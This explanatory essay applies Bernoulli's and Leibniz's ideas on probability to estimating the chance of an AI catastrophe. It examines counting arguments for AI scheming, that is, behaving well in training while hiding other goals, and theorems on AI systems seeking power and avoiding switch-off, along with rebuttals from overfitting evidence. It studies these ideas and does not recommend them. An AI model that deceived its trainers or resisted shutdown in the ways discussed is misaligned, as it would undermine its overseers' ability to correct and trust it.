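# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe when there are no cases to count

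## Dice, diseases and the origin of the problem

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people misusing them, kill very many people or permanently end human control over human affairs. It is existential if humanity cannot recover. An epidemic that a small group engineered with an AI system's help would count if it killed enough people. So would a takeover by AI systems that nobody could switch off afterwards. Governments that regulate AI and companies that build it have reason to ask how likely such an event is.

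A die has six faces, alike in shape and weight, so we can work out that the chance of rolling a six is one in six without throwing it. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI development could turn out. There are also no past cases to consult, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

Anyone who offers a number also has to specify how many deaths count as "very many", and over what period. Two people who agree about everything else can appear to disagree because one is estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and the other the chance of one by 2100. Settling both points still leaves the harder question of what the number measures and where it could come from.

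### Three meanings of probability

People use the word "probability" for at least three things. It can mean the share of equally possible outcomes, or cases, in which something happens. A die can land in six equally possible ways and one of them is a six, so the probability of a six is 1/6. It can also mean an observed frequency. Someone who throws the die 6,000 times and counts 1,010 sixes would report a probability of about 0.17. Finally, it can mean a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is, as shown for instance by the bets she would accept. Someone whose degree of belief in a six is 1/6 will pay up to one pound for a ticket that is worth six pounds if a six comes up.

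With a well-made die the three numbers agree, so the difference in meaning hardly matters. It does matter for an AI catastrophe, because there is no agreed list of equally likely cases, and the observed frequency is zero over a history that nobody knows how to divide into trials. A person can still have a degree of belief and bet on it, but other people would need a reason beyond the bet itself to share that belief.

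The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli, in *The Art of Conjecturing*, ran into the same difficulty with deaths and the weather. The book was unfinished when he died in 1705 and was published in 1713. The earlier parts deal largely with games of chance. In Part IV he tried to apply the calculations to civil, moral and economic matters, and he had to explain what a probability is outside such games.

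Bernoulli defined probability as a degree of certainty, which differs from complete certainty as a part differs from the whole. If complete certainty consists of five parts, of which three support an event happening and two support it not happening, the event has 3/5 of certainty. Bernoulli believed that the future was already fixed. The position, speed and distance of a die as it leaves the hand determine how it will land, just as the motions of the heavenly bodies determine an eclipse. People call an eclipse necessary and a throw of a die a matter of chance only because astronomers can calculate eclipses and nobody can calculate the throw. Eclipses were also considered matters of chance before astronomers learned to calculate them. On this account, probability depends on what a person knows, so two people who know different things can reasonably give different probabilities for the same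 event.

That sounds like a degree of belief, but Bernoulli worked out his fractions by counting cases, and where he could not count cases he used observed frequencies. Schneider (1984), in *The Role of Leibniz and Jakob Bernoulli for the Development of Probability*, remarked that the philosopher Ian Hacking tried to sort Bernoulli's concept under modern labels and had to admit that it fitted none of them. Bernoulli did not choose between the three meanings. That distinction came later, and it is useful for keeping arguments about AI apart.

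### Equal cases and unequal ones

The counting rule calculates the probability of an event by dividing the number of cases in which it happens by the total number of cases. Bernoulli added the condition that all the cases must be able to happen equally easily. When they could not, he adjusted the count, so that a case three times as easy as each of the others counted as three.

If something can turn out in three ways, A, B and C, a plain count gives each a probability of 1/3. If A happens three times as easily as B or C, it gets a weight of 3 and the others get 1 each, so A has a probability of 3/5 and the other two have 1/5 each. In general, if the cases have weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … *w*ₙ, the probability of case *i* is *w*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. A plain count gives every case the same weight, but that is one choice among many, and a list of cases yields no probabilities until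 somebody chooses the weights. Mathematicians call a rule that assigns weights in this way a measure.

It is easy to miscount cases, even with two dice. A total of seven is more likely than a total of eight, but the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz counted three cases for each in 1714, according to a translator's note in Bernoulli and Leibniz (2006), *Quelques échanges*, a French edition of their letters. The pairs that make seven are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4, and the pairs that make eight are 2 and 6, 3 and 5, and 4 and 4. However, a pair of different numbers can come up in two ways, since either die may show either number, while 4 and 4 can come up in only one. Seven therefore has six cases out of 36, and eight has five. Counting correctly requires knowing that there are two separate dice, each of which can show any face, and the list of pairs doesn't show this.

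Bernoulli treated the faces of a die as equally likely because the faces are similar and the weight is uniform, so there is no reason why one face should be more prone to fall than another. Later writers turned the last part of this reasoning into a general rule, now called the principle of indifference, that possibilities should be given equal probability when nothing known favours one over another.

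Bernoulli knew more than the principle requires. He knew that the faces of a die were alike, and he pointed out that the inventors of games of chance had designed them so that each case could happen equally easily. A stranger who has been told only that a die has six faces can also apply the principle and arrive at 1/6, but on much weaker grounds. If the die is loaded, he will be wrong and have no way to notice. Nobody designed the possible outcomes of AI development to happen equally easily, so giving them equal weights would have to rest, like the stranger's estimate, on not knowing of any difference between them.

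### Three ships

Equal probabilities can be the best available answer and still need to change as soon as better information arrives. Bernoulli imagined that three ships leave port and news arrives that one has sunk. Someone who knows only the number of ships has no reason to pick one over another, and gives each a 1/3 probability of being the one that sank. Bernoulli then supposed he remembered that one ship was older and more decayed than the others, had poor sails and yards, and sailed under a new and inexperienced skipper. He judged it surely more probable that this was the ship that sank.

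He gave no figure for this, but suppose the rotten ship was four times as easy to lose as either of the others. His correction for unequal cases then makes the probability that it was the one lost 4/6, or two thirds, and leaves 1/6 for each of the sound ships. The factor of four is a judgement about timber, rigging and seamanship, and can't be found by counting ships.

Specific knowledge can also override an average. If we ask how much more likely a man of twenty is to outlive a man of sixty, we have only their ages to go on. But if the young man is Peter, who is sickly and lives intemperately, then old Paul may have excellent reason to expect to outlive him. Bernoulli's rule was to consider every argument we can find on both sides. Applied to AI, the rule means that a count of possible systems, or an average over past technologies, is enough only for someone who knows nothing more specific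 about the systems in question.

Bernoulli used multiplication to find the force of an argument that may not hold and, even if it holds, may not produce the effect. Suppose a man's brother has not written for a long time, and business may be the reason. If the brother has business in 3 cases out of 4, and business would stop his letters in 1 case out of 2 (the figures are only for illustration), then business accounts for the silence with a force of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

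Bernoulli foresaw "frequent delusions" in the use of such rules, and his best example concerns a murder. Someone in a crowd stabs a man. Witnesses saw that the killer wore a black cloak, and Gracchus is one of four men in black cloaks, so the odds are 3 to 1 that he is innocent. The witnesses also saw that the killer had red hair, and Gracchus is one of three red-haired men, which on its own makes the odds 2 to 1. Multiplying gives 6 to 1 in favour of innocence. But neither of the other red-haired men wore a black cloak, so Gracchus is certainly the killer. The multiplication went wrong because it treated the cloak and the hair as separate arguments, when the killer had to have both. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of successive steps towards an AI catastrophe can make the same kind of mistake, and get a figure that is too high or too low, by overlooking how the steps depend on one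 another.

### What nobody can enumerate

Bernoulli discovered the limits of counting well before he wrote Part IV. Mattmüller (2014), in *The difficult birth of stochastics*, traced the discovery to a diary entry from the winter of 1685/86, in which Bernoulli considered how a marriage contract should split a couple's expected inheritances if one of them died. He first assumed that every order of deaths in the two families was equally probable, then realized that the bride would probably outlive her father and her father-in-law. He tried to correct the calculation by using the number of diseases that could kill each person, but came to doubt that too and noted that no general solution of this sort was possible. He concluded that the safest way to estimate a probability in such matters is from the outcome, observed many times in similar examples.

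Bernoulli gave the reasons at more length in Part IV. Nobody can determine how many diseases may attack the innumerable parts of the body at each age, or how much more easily plague kills than dropsy, or dropsy than fever. Nor can anyone determine the daily changes in the air well enough to forecast next month's weather. In games that depend on shrewdness or agility, one would need to understand the players' minds and bodies well enough to list the cases in which each would win. In all these examples, the causes are hidden and combine in endless ways, so nobody can list the possible cases. Even with a list, nobody would know how much weight to give each case, and both problems also apply to AI.

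His remedy was to count outcomes instead of causes. One should presume, he wrote, that a thing can happen in the future in as many cases as it happened in similar circumstances in the past. Suppose three hundred men of the same age and body type as a man named Titius were observed, and two hundred of them died within ten years. Then there are twice as many cases in which Titius dies within a decade as cases in which he lives longer, and the probability of his death is 2/3. This method doesn't require a list of diseases, and the frequency already reflects how easily each one kills, because the deadlier diseases killed more of the three hundred.

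The estimate then depends on which men count as "similar". Statisticians now call a group like the three hundred men a reference class, a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to supply a frequency for a new one. Bernoulli matched the men to Titius by age and build. Matching by trade and town as well might have given a different fraction, from fewer men. Data were scarce even for mortality. Bernoulli repeatedly asked Leibniz for a tract on life annuities by the Dutch statesman Johan de Witt, which contained a large mortality table, but never got it. According to Mattmüller, an almost complete lack of data kept Bernoulli from finishing even one full application of his method.

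### The urn

Bernoulli remarked that even the most foolish person knows by instinct that more observations mean less danger of error. He wanted to settle the less obvious question of whether the probability of having found the true ratio rises without limit as observations accumulate, or approaches a ceiling, so that one could never be more than, say, three-quarters certain. If there were a ceiling, he admitted, the attempt to find the numbers of cases by experiment would fail.

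Bernoulli posed the question using an urn that holds 3,000 white tokens and 2,000 black ones. Someone who doesn't know these numbers draws a token, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Bernoulli proved that for any range around the true share of white tokens, however narrow, and any odds, however long, some finite number of draws will make the observed share more likely, by at least those odds, to fall inside the range than outside it. Sylla (2014), in *Tercentenary of Ars Conjectandi (1713)*, described this as a rigorous proof of what mathematicians now call the weak law of large numbers. The theorem needs a range because the probability of observing a ratio of exactly three to two falls as the number of draws grows.

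Bernoulli worked out one example. The true share is 30/50, and 25,550 draws make the observed share more than a thousand times likelier to fall between 29/50 and 31/50 than outside that range. Raising the odds to ten thousand to one takes 31,258 draws, and each further factor of ten takes another 5,708. These figures are higher than necessary. After *n* draws, the observed share typically differs from 0.6 by the square root of 0.24/*n*. For odds of a thousand to one, the margin of 0.02 has to be about 3.29 times that typical difference, which gives *n* = 0.24 × (3.29/0.02)², or roughly 6,500. By either calculation, it takes thousands of draws to estimate the frequency of a common event to within two percentage points.

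The proof depends on the urn's contents staying the same. Each token is put back after it is drawn, so the ratio remains three to two and no draw affects another. The French translator of Bernoulli and Leibniz pointed out that the method is valid only in stable conditions.

In the foreword to his translation of Part IV, Bernoulli (2005), *On the Law of Large Numbers*, Oscar Sheynin observed that Bernoulli derived the behaviour of the draws from a given ratio, then wrote as if he had also solved the reverse problem of finding the ratio from the draws. Sheynin credited Thomas Bayes with seeing that these are two problems. To say how probable each possible ratio is after some draws, one has to say how probable it was before the first draw, which again means choosing weights. These starting weights hardly matter after 25,550 draws, unless they ruled out the true ratio from the beginning, but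 they matter a good deal after three draws, and before any draw the answer depends on them entirely.

At best, the theorem gives what Bernoulli called moral certainty, a probability so close to complete certainty that the difference is imperceptible. He suggested 99/100 or 999/1000, and wanted magistrates to fix the figure so that judges could not favour one side. In ordinary life, he thought, people have to treat what is morally certain as simply certain. If 999/1000 is morally certain, then something with a probability of 1/1000 is "morally impossible". That convention suits a court of law but not decisions about a catastrophe, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a billion lives is an expected loss of a million.

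### Leibniz's objections

*Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*, the English edition of letters Leibniz and Bernoulli exchanged from 1703 to 1705, records their disagreement about whether an urn is a fair model of anything outside gambling. Bernoulli described his theorem to Leibniz in October 1703. Leibniz replied later that year that estimating probabilities is extremely useful, but he doubted that a finite number of experiments could determine events that depend on infinitely many circumstances. Nature has habits, he wrote, but they hold only for the most part. New diseases keep breaking out, he argued, so no number of recorded deaths can set limits on what may happen later.

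Beeley's *Promoting and Perfecting the ars conjectandi* connects these doubts with Leibniz's experience as a lawyer and diplomat. Two legal cases seldom share all their circumstances, so one can seldom serve as a model for the other. Leibniz therefore thought that in legal and political matters, an accurate review of the circumstances was more useful than fine calculation.

Bernoulli answered in April 1704. He argued that even if there are infinitely many diseases, the ratio between two infinite quantities can be finite, and one can express it closely enough for practical use. He conceded that new diseases could make old observations unreliable. Anyone who used daily observations from London or Paris to determine how long our ancient forefathers lived would be badly wrong. If diseases multiply with time, one must make new observations, just as one would if somebody had changed the tokens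 in an urn.

Counting again is a good answer for mortality, because a new disease adds deaths to the registers and the next count includes them. It is a much weaker answer for AI. Developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, so a record of how earlier systems behaved may not apply to the current ones. Counting again also means waiting until the change has shown up in results, and after an existential catastrophe nobody would be able to use the new count.

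Leibniz also objected that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so an astronomer who draws a simple curve through a comet's observed positions cannot tell from those positions alone that it is the comet's path. Suppose that a quantity has the values 0, 1 and 2 at times 0, 1 and 2. The straight line *y* = *x* fits, and the natural forecast for time 3 is 3. But the curve *y* = *x* + *k* · *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) fits just as exactly for any number *k*, because the added term is zero at all three times. At time 3 it gives 3 + 6*k*, which can be any number, so the observations by themselves do not support any forecast.

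Bernoulli conceded most of this. He replied that a fifth observed point on a parabola does strengthen the case for the parabola, since it rules out a vast number of curves that pass through the first four points and miss the fifth. But he admitted that any such conjecture would be flimsy unless we assume the true curve is simple. He was willing to assume it, "since we see everywhere that nature follows the simplest paths".

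That premise comes from outside the observations, and its reliability depends on the subject. Astronomers have a physical theory that explains why comets follow simple paths. With AI, a record without a catastrophe is equally consistent with a small, constant danger and with one that stays near zero until AI systems pass some level of ability, then climbs steeply. A constant danger gives the simpler curve, but nobody has a theory of AI development that would make that simplicity evidence for it.

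Leibniz and Bernoulli disagreed less than their arguments suggest. Leibniz conceded in his first reply that an empirical estimate, though never perfect, could be useful and sufficient in practice, and Bernoulli claimed only that he could find the ratio to within limits. Bernoulli put much of his side of the exchange into Part IV, where he answered the objections of "certain learned men" without naming Leibniz.

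### Judging without calculating

In a letter of late 1704, Leibniz described a different source of good judgement. Bernoulli had told him that summer that most card games, and draughts even more so, had too many combinations to calculate. Leibniz replied that in chess, or in a card game such as ombre, it is hard to calculate how much better one move is than another, but one can generally tell which is better. He wrote that clever players do this by weighing a great many considerations, much as people do in military and medical affairs, and that this "itself is an art also" (in English translation).

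Leibniz credited the experienced player only with knowing which move is better, and he said in the same sentence that the size of the difference is hard to calculate. Schneider found that in his own work, too, Leibniz could rank degrees of probability but could not attach numbers to them. An experienced physician may be right that one patient is in more danger than another and still have no sound basis for putting the first patient's risk at 12 per cent. In the same way, someone who knows AI systems well might correctly judge one plan for releasing them to be more dangerous than another, without being able to put a trustworthy probability on either.

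Players, soldiers and physicians also learn from results. Bernoulli called his science stochastics, a word that Mattmüller traced to Plato's dialogue *Philebus*. Plato says there that any craft without arithmetic, measurement and weighing would be left with guesswork and a skill in hitting the mark, which people strengthen by exercise and effort. Bernoulli used this word for an unmeasured skill to name his art of measurement. Nobody has had practice with AI catastrophes, so a person's judgement about them has to draw on practice in something else.

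### Five ways of giving an answer

Most people who now try to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe use one of five approaches, each of which starts from something in Part IV or in the letters. Some count possible cases. They consider all the AI systems that training might produce and ask what share would be dangerous, so they must decide how much weight to give each possibility. In Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle, one question about a random line has several answers, depending on how the possible lines are weighted. Others count observed cases, such as past accidents, earlier technologies or repeated runs of a single AI system. If the event has never occurred, they need a way to get from a count of zero to a probability, and the classic formula for this is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession.

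A third group splits the catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each and multiplies them, as Bernoulli did with his silent brother. A fourth estimates the overall probability directly from experience, as marine insurers long did when they priced a single voyage. The last group declines to give a single number. It holds, as the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight did, that some uncertainties have no definite numerical measure.

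## Counting the possible AI systems

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and give the parameters random starting values. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then changes the parameters a little at a time, in directions that improve the network's score on some examples or tasks. A great many settings of the parameters would earn a good score, and the developers do not choose which one training produces.

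In a counting argument, researchers treat those settings as equally likely, as Bernoulli treated the faces of a die. If most of the settings that score well belong to dangerous systems, they reason, then training will probably produce a dangerous one. This method requires no record of past catastrophes, and anyone can apply it to systems that nobody has built yet.

### Why there may be more schemers

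The most developed counting argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) illustrated it with a system that developers reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, a limited stretch of activity in training. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, because it has to value the coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. But a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. It still has a reason to collect coins for now, because further training would probably change its goals if it performed badly.

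Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible systems that get high reward. According to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, we should then expect SGD to select a schemer, other things being equal.

The strict argument counts only the AI systems that survive selection for good performance, which makes it better than the crudest arguments of its type. Those say only that most possible AI systems are dangerous, and so ignore the developers' power to select. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to make a car, but carmakers still make cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. A schemer survives selection by doing what the developers reward, so adding more tests of its behaviour may not remove it.

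The argument assumes that scheming would work as a strategy, and Carlsmith had doubts about this. SGD might keep changing a system's goals even while the system performs well. The system might also never gain enough power to justify the wait.

Carlsmith also doubted the step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer", since SGD may favour one class of systems over another for reasons unrelated to how many members each has. He gave more weight to what he called the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of ways still matters in this argument. A system might also behave well in training because it wants the staff who built it to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility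 the same weight, because only one peculiar goal leads to it.

Carlsmith admitted that the hazy argument is unprincipled, though it is the one he finds persuasive. Overall, he estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that scheming would be a substantial part of why a system performs well in training, given that the system is goal-directed, somewhat better than human level, aware of its situation and trained by the standard methods of 2023. This is not a probability of catastrophe, and he reached it by weighing several other considerations along with the count.

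Behind the argument about scheming is a wider claim that few possible goals are compatible with human survival. Humans need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and on this view most goals would destroy these conditions if something very powerful pursued them without limit. An AI is therefore unlikely to end up with one of the few safe goals. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he thought only a very small set of objective functions would avoid a catastrophe if an AI maximised them.

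Carlsmith has pointed out that refusing to count also raises a problem. Suppose we know only that one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer. Almost everybody would say that any particular resident has about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. Nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to commit murder, so this answer seems to depend on some version of the principle of indifference. People who reject the principle still have to explain why the answer looks right.

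### What Turner's theorems count

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the link between goals and power exact in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The researchers held the environment fixed and asked for how many reward functions a given action would be optimal.

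Suppose, for example, that an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leaves it in state A forever, or keep running and settle permanently in state B, C or D. If it cares about its average reward over the long run, it should go to the state with the highest reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and A gets the highest reward in 6 of them. Staying on is therefore optimal in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases. If there are *n* final states that the agent can reach only by staying on, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows.

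The general theorems extend this to environments with a certain symmetry, where the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, plus some extra. The action with more options is then optimal for at least half of the ways to rearrange any given reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the bound to three quarters for one small environment. It also suggests that in the arcade game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for the character to die immediately.

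The paper also defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. Suppose each state's reward is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state receives 1/2 per step on average, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one receives 2/3. The second agent therefore has more power. In many environments, an agent has the least power when it is switched off.

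These results are proofs, and they answer the objection that people expect AI systems to seek power only because humans do. But they are about optimal agents that can observe their whole environment. Turner and Tadepalli noted that the real world is not fully observable and that trained systems may not be even approximately optimal, and they extended the analysis to other kinds of decision-makers.

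The theorems also don't show how likely any reward function is. They count each rearrangement of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random. In the example above, a developer who wants the system to accept being switched off can put the highest reward on A. Turner and colleagues stated that their measure of power depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions, and showed that a distribution concentrated on the switched-off state gives that state the most power. They made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI systems might become plausible.

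Turner has since rejected this use of his work. In 2024 he described his two papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems. He thinks reward in training mainly controls how strongly SGD strengthens or weakens what a network has just done, and that we can't infer from this whether the trained network will seek reward. If he is right, counting reward functions is not a way to count the possible results of training. He concluded that counting arguments give almost no evidence that language models trained in the usual way, on text and then on human feedback, will become schemers. He still worries about people who deliberately turn models into autonomous agents and give them large projects, and about misuse by states.

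### Three answers about one chord

Carlsmith noted that the space of possible goals seems to be infinite, so a count of goals is a stand-in for a measure over that space. In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle that shows why even a uniform measure, which spreads the weight evenly, isn't neutral.

A triangle with three equal sides sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. If we randomly draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle), how likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides?

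One way to draw a random chord is to pick two random points on the circumference and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point, its corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first, so the probability that it is longer is 1/3.

We could also pick a direction from the centre, then a distance between 0 and 1 along that radius, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is 1/2 from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer, so the chord is longer than a side whenever the distance we picked is less than 1/2. The probability is therefore 1/2.

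Or we could throw a dart at the disc so that it is equally likely to land in any two regions of the same area, and draw the chord that has the dart at its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the dart lands within 1/2 of the centre. The points within that distance form a disc of area π/4, and the whole disc has area π, so the probability is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct. In each, the chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies within 1/2 of the centre, but the three procedures give that distance different probability distributions. The first spreads chords evenly over angles, the second over distances and the third over areas. Bertrand's question has a single answer only once someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

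The same thing happens with a finite list if we can group the items in more than one way. Carlsmith imagined guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If every restaurant gets equal weight, the probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 1,000/1,101, or about 91 per cent. If every cuisine gets equal weight, it is 1/3. Someone who knew how Bob chooses would know which calculation was closer. Similarly, giving every possible AI goal equal weight might make scheming nearly certain, while giving "schemer" and "non-schemer" equal weight would make the probability of scheming 50 per cent.

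### Which variable comes first

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a way to keep the principle of indifference and avoid these contradictions. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) quote his rule in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Under this rule, if one variable explains another, the starting probabilities for the second must come from those for the first, so only the possible values of the first should get equal weights.

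Suppose a factory makes metal cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less. Spreading the probability evenly over the length of the side gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over the volume gives 1/8, since a cube with a half-metre side has a volume of one eighth of a cubic metre. If a worker sets the length on a cutting machine, the length explains the volume, so Huemer's rule gives 1/2. If the worker pours a chosen quantity of metal into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the length, so the rule gives 1/8. The rule can therefore settle the puzzle only for someone who knows something about how the factory works.

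Belrose and Pope, two AI researchers who reject the principle altogether, argued that the counting argument for scheming fails even under Huemer's restriction, because it requires goals to be more basic than behaviour. They would be if an AI system stored its goal in one part and used a separate part to pursue whatever goal was stored there. Belrose and Pope think a trained network is more likely to contain many habits that apply in particular situations, and that "goal" is a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour.

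They illustrated this with a hospital system that asks a language model for several operating plans, estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. We could say its goal is to avoid lawsuits. But they argued that if it considered vastly more plans, it would probably find ones that wrongly get low estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's administrators. Its behaviour depends on which plans the language model tends to propose and on quirks in the scoring, and a list of possible goals includes neither.

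Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain a good deal of human behaviour. Someone buys a ticket to New York because she wants to be there and has worked out that the flight will take her. If future systems plan as deliberately, it will be reasonable to explain their behaviour by their goals. But that would not make goals basic in Huemer's sense, because something in training would still have produced them, and their starting probabilities would have to come from that.

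### The networks that should have memorised

Belrose and Pope's main objection is that counting arguments have already led to a false prediction about neural networks. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, for instance because it has memorised the answers. Doing well on new examples requires a network to compute something fairly specific, while an overfitting network only has to match the training examples and can do anything elsewhere. There are therefore far more ways to overfit, so the strict argument implies that SGD should select an overfitting network.

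In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add two four-digit numbers. Each number can take 10,000 values, from 0000 to 9999, so there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million addition problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. There are therefore 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, functions that assign one of these answers to each problem. The training set contained 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of the functions answer all of them correctly.

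Almost none of the functions that fit the training data can add. Belrose and Pope reported that the share that gets more than half of the other problems right was too small for their software to compute, but we can make a rough estimate by hand. Let *N* be the number of remaining problems, about 100 million. There are at most 2^*N* ways to choose which problems a function gets right, and a randomly chosen function gets any particular set of *N*/2 problems right with a probability of (1/19,999)^(*N*/2). The share is therefore at most about 2^*N* ÷ 19,999^(*N*/2), which is one in 10^185,000,000. Networks trained on this task do generalise to problems they have not seen, although someone who gave every fitting function equal weight would be almost certain that they would fail.

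Larger networks can represent more functions, so the count also implies that they should generalise worse. But Belrose and Pope pointed out that, with suitable settings, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never do worse.

Some settings of a network's parameters fit the training data but fail on new examples, as an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed. They changed the training score so that it rewarded a network for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, in a task where guessing would score 50. Ordinary SGD on the same task produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples, even though many of the poisoned networks had parameters close to those it found.

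So the inference from "most functions that fit the training data have this property" to "the trained network will probably have it" failed badly in a case where we can check the answer. Belrose and Pope considered the same inference worthless when applied to scheming, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

The overfitting case does not support that figure by itself, because rejecting equal weights removes one argument for a high probability without giving a reason for a low one. For the low figure, they relied on other evidence about which functions networks tend to learn. They said, for example, that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Their essay only briefly defended this claim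 about what training favours. It is also far from obvious that a tendency observed in simple tasks would prevent a very capable system from telling a test from a real opportunity.

### What should be counted?

Carlsmith accepted that the hazy argument would have led people to give overfitting a substantial probability, and said this was reasonable before anyone had seen the results. He returned to the example of Bob, who now also chooses among 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Anyone who knew only these numbers would have given the cinema a substantial probability. If we then learn that Bob played golf, we learn something about his taste in leisure but hardly anything about whether he likes Chinese food. If SGD's success at generalising is evidence that it favours some type of network, critics need to say what the type is and show that schemers don't belong to it.

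This demand is fair, and it weakens the hazy argument without refuting it. Someone with no information about SGD may be right to take scheming seriously, but the same reasoning would have misled her about overfitting. Having seen counting fail once, she should be readier to give it up as soon as any direct evidence arrives. Carlsmith agreed with this last point. He wrote that if we have good evidence about what training favours, it matters much less whether counting is the right way to reason without it.

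Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected instead that the overfitting argument counts functions when it should count parameter settings. SGD adjusts parameters, and many settings can compute the same function. Hubinger used computer programs as an example. A short program that draws a straight line can carry any amount of useless code and still draw the line, so a great many programs draw it. A program that memorises a long list of points has to use most of its length for the list, which leaves little room for useless code.

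Counting programs instead of functions can reverse the result. Suppose programs are strings of 20 binary digits, and a program for a simple rule uses 5 of them and ignores the rest. Then 2^15 = 32,768 strings compute the simple rule. Suppose also that 1,000 different functions memorise the data, and that each needs all 20 digits and so has only one string. The memorising functions outnumber the simple rule by 1,000 to 1, but the strings that compute the simple rule outnumber the strings that memorise by about 33 to 1. A count over parameters can therefore predict that networks generalise, so the overfitting case does not refute it.

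A count over parameters doesn't necessarily favour honest systems. In a discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one defender of counting arguments remarked that a program which picks a goal at random can be very short. If such a program can also work out that good behaviour in training would serve whatever goal it has picked, it will pass every test. The same writer conceded that deceiving people takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its false story. A count may therefore favour schemers if it gives most weight to short programs, but disfavour them if it penalises slow ones.

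The parameters of real networks would be a better thing to count, but Hubinger did not provide a count. He said he would be happy to count over them, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. Turner took much the same position. Belrose objected that a calculation weighted by the real distribution of starting values does not use the principle of indifference, and so should not be called a counting argument.

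In another reply, made in 2026, a defender of counting arguments tried to avoid choosing any particular measure. Of all the possible parameter settings of a gigantic network, some fraction would produce superintelligent systems, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those systems would be friendly to people. The same seems true of almost any other space we might choose, unless we weight it in favor of friendly systems. On this view, we can be uncertain about the measure and still be confident that friendly systems are rare.

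His opponent answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce little more than a lump of brain tissue. Yet evolution easily produces animals that are cleverer than a mouse and have legs, because legs help an animal survive and natural selection preserves traits that do. Counting the possible sequences would therefore wrongly suggest that such clever animals almost never have legs.

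The example shows that a property can be extremely rare under every neutral-looking measure and still be common among the things a selection process produces. Friendliness may not be like legs, though. Legs help the animal that has them, but it is an open question whether real concern for people would help a system in training more than a convincing imitation would. The reply from rarity establishes only that friendliness needs a cause. Developers have to apply enough of the right selection to produce it, and nobody yet knows how much that takes.

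### Measuring the space of parameters

Equal cases of Bernoulli's kind do exist for one step in making a neural network. Developers draw the starting values of the parameters from a distribution they have specified, usually a uniform one or a bell curve. The principle of indifference isn't needed to choose a measure here, because people designed the randomness, as they did with dice. Researchers can then ask how much of this distribution belongs to networks that behave in a given way.

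Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to estimate this. They set a limit on how much a trained network's behaviour could change, then moved away from its parameters in random directions and recorded how far they could go in each before reaching that limit. From these distances they calculated the local volume, which is the size of the surrounding region weighted by the distribution of a network's starting values. This is the probability that randomly drawn starting values would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one, without any training.

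For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimated this probability at one in 10^360,000,000. They compared it to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe about 4.5 million times in a row. Yet ordinary training produced this model. So even if friendly systems make up only a tiny share of the possible systems, that is no evidence that training will fail to produce them.

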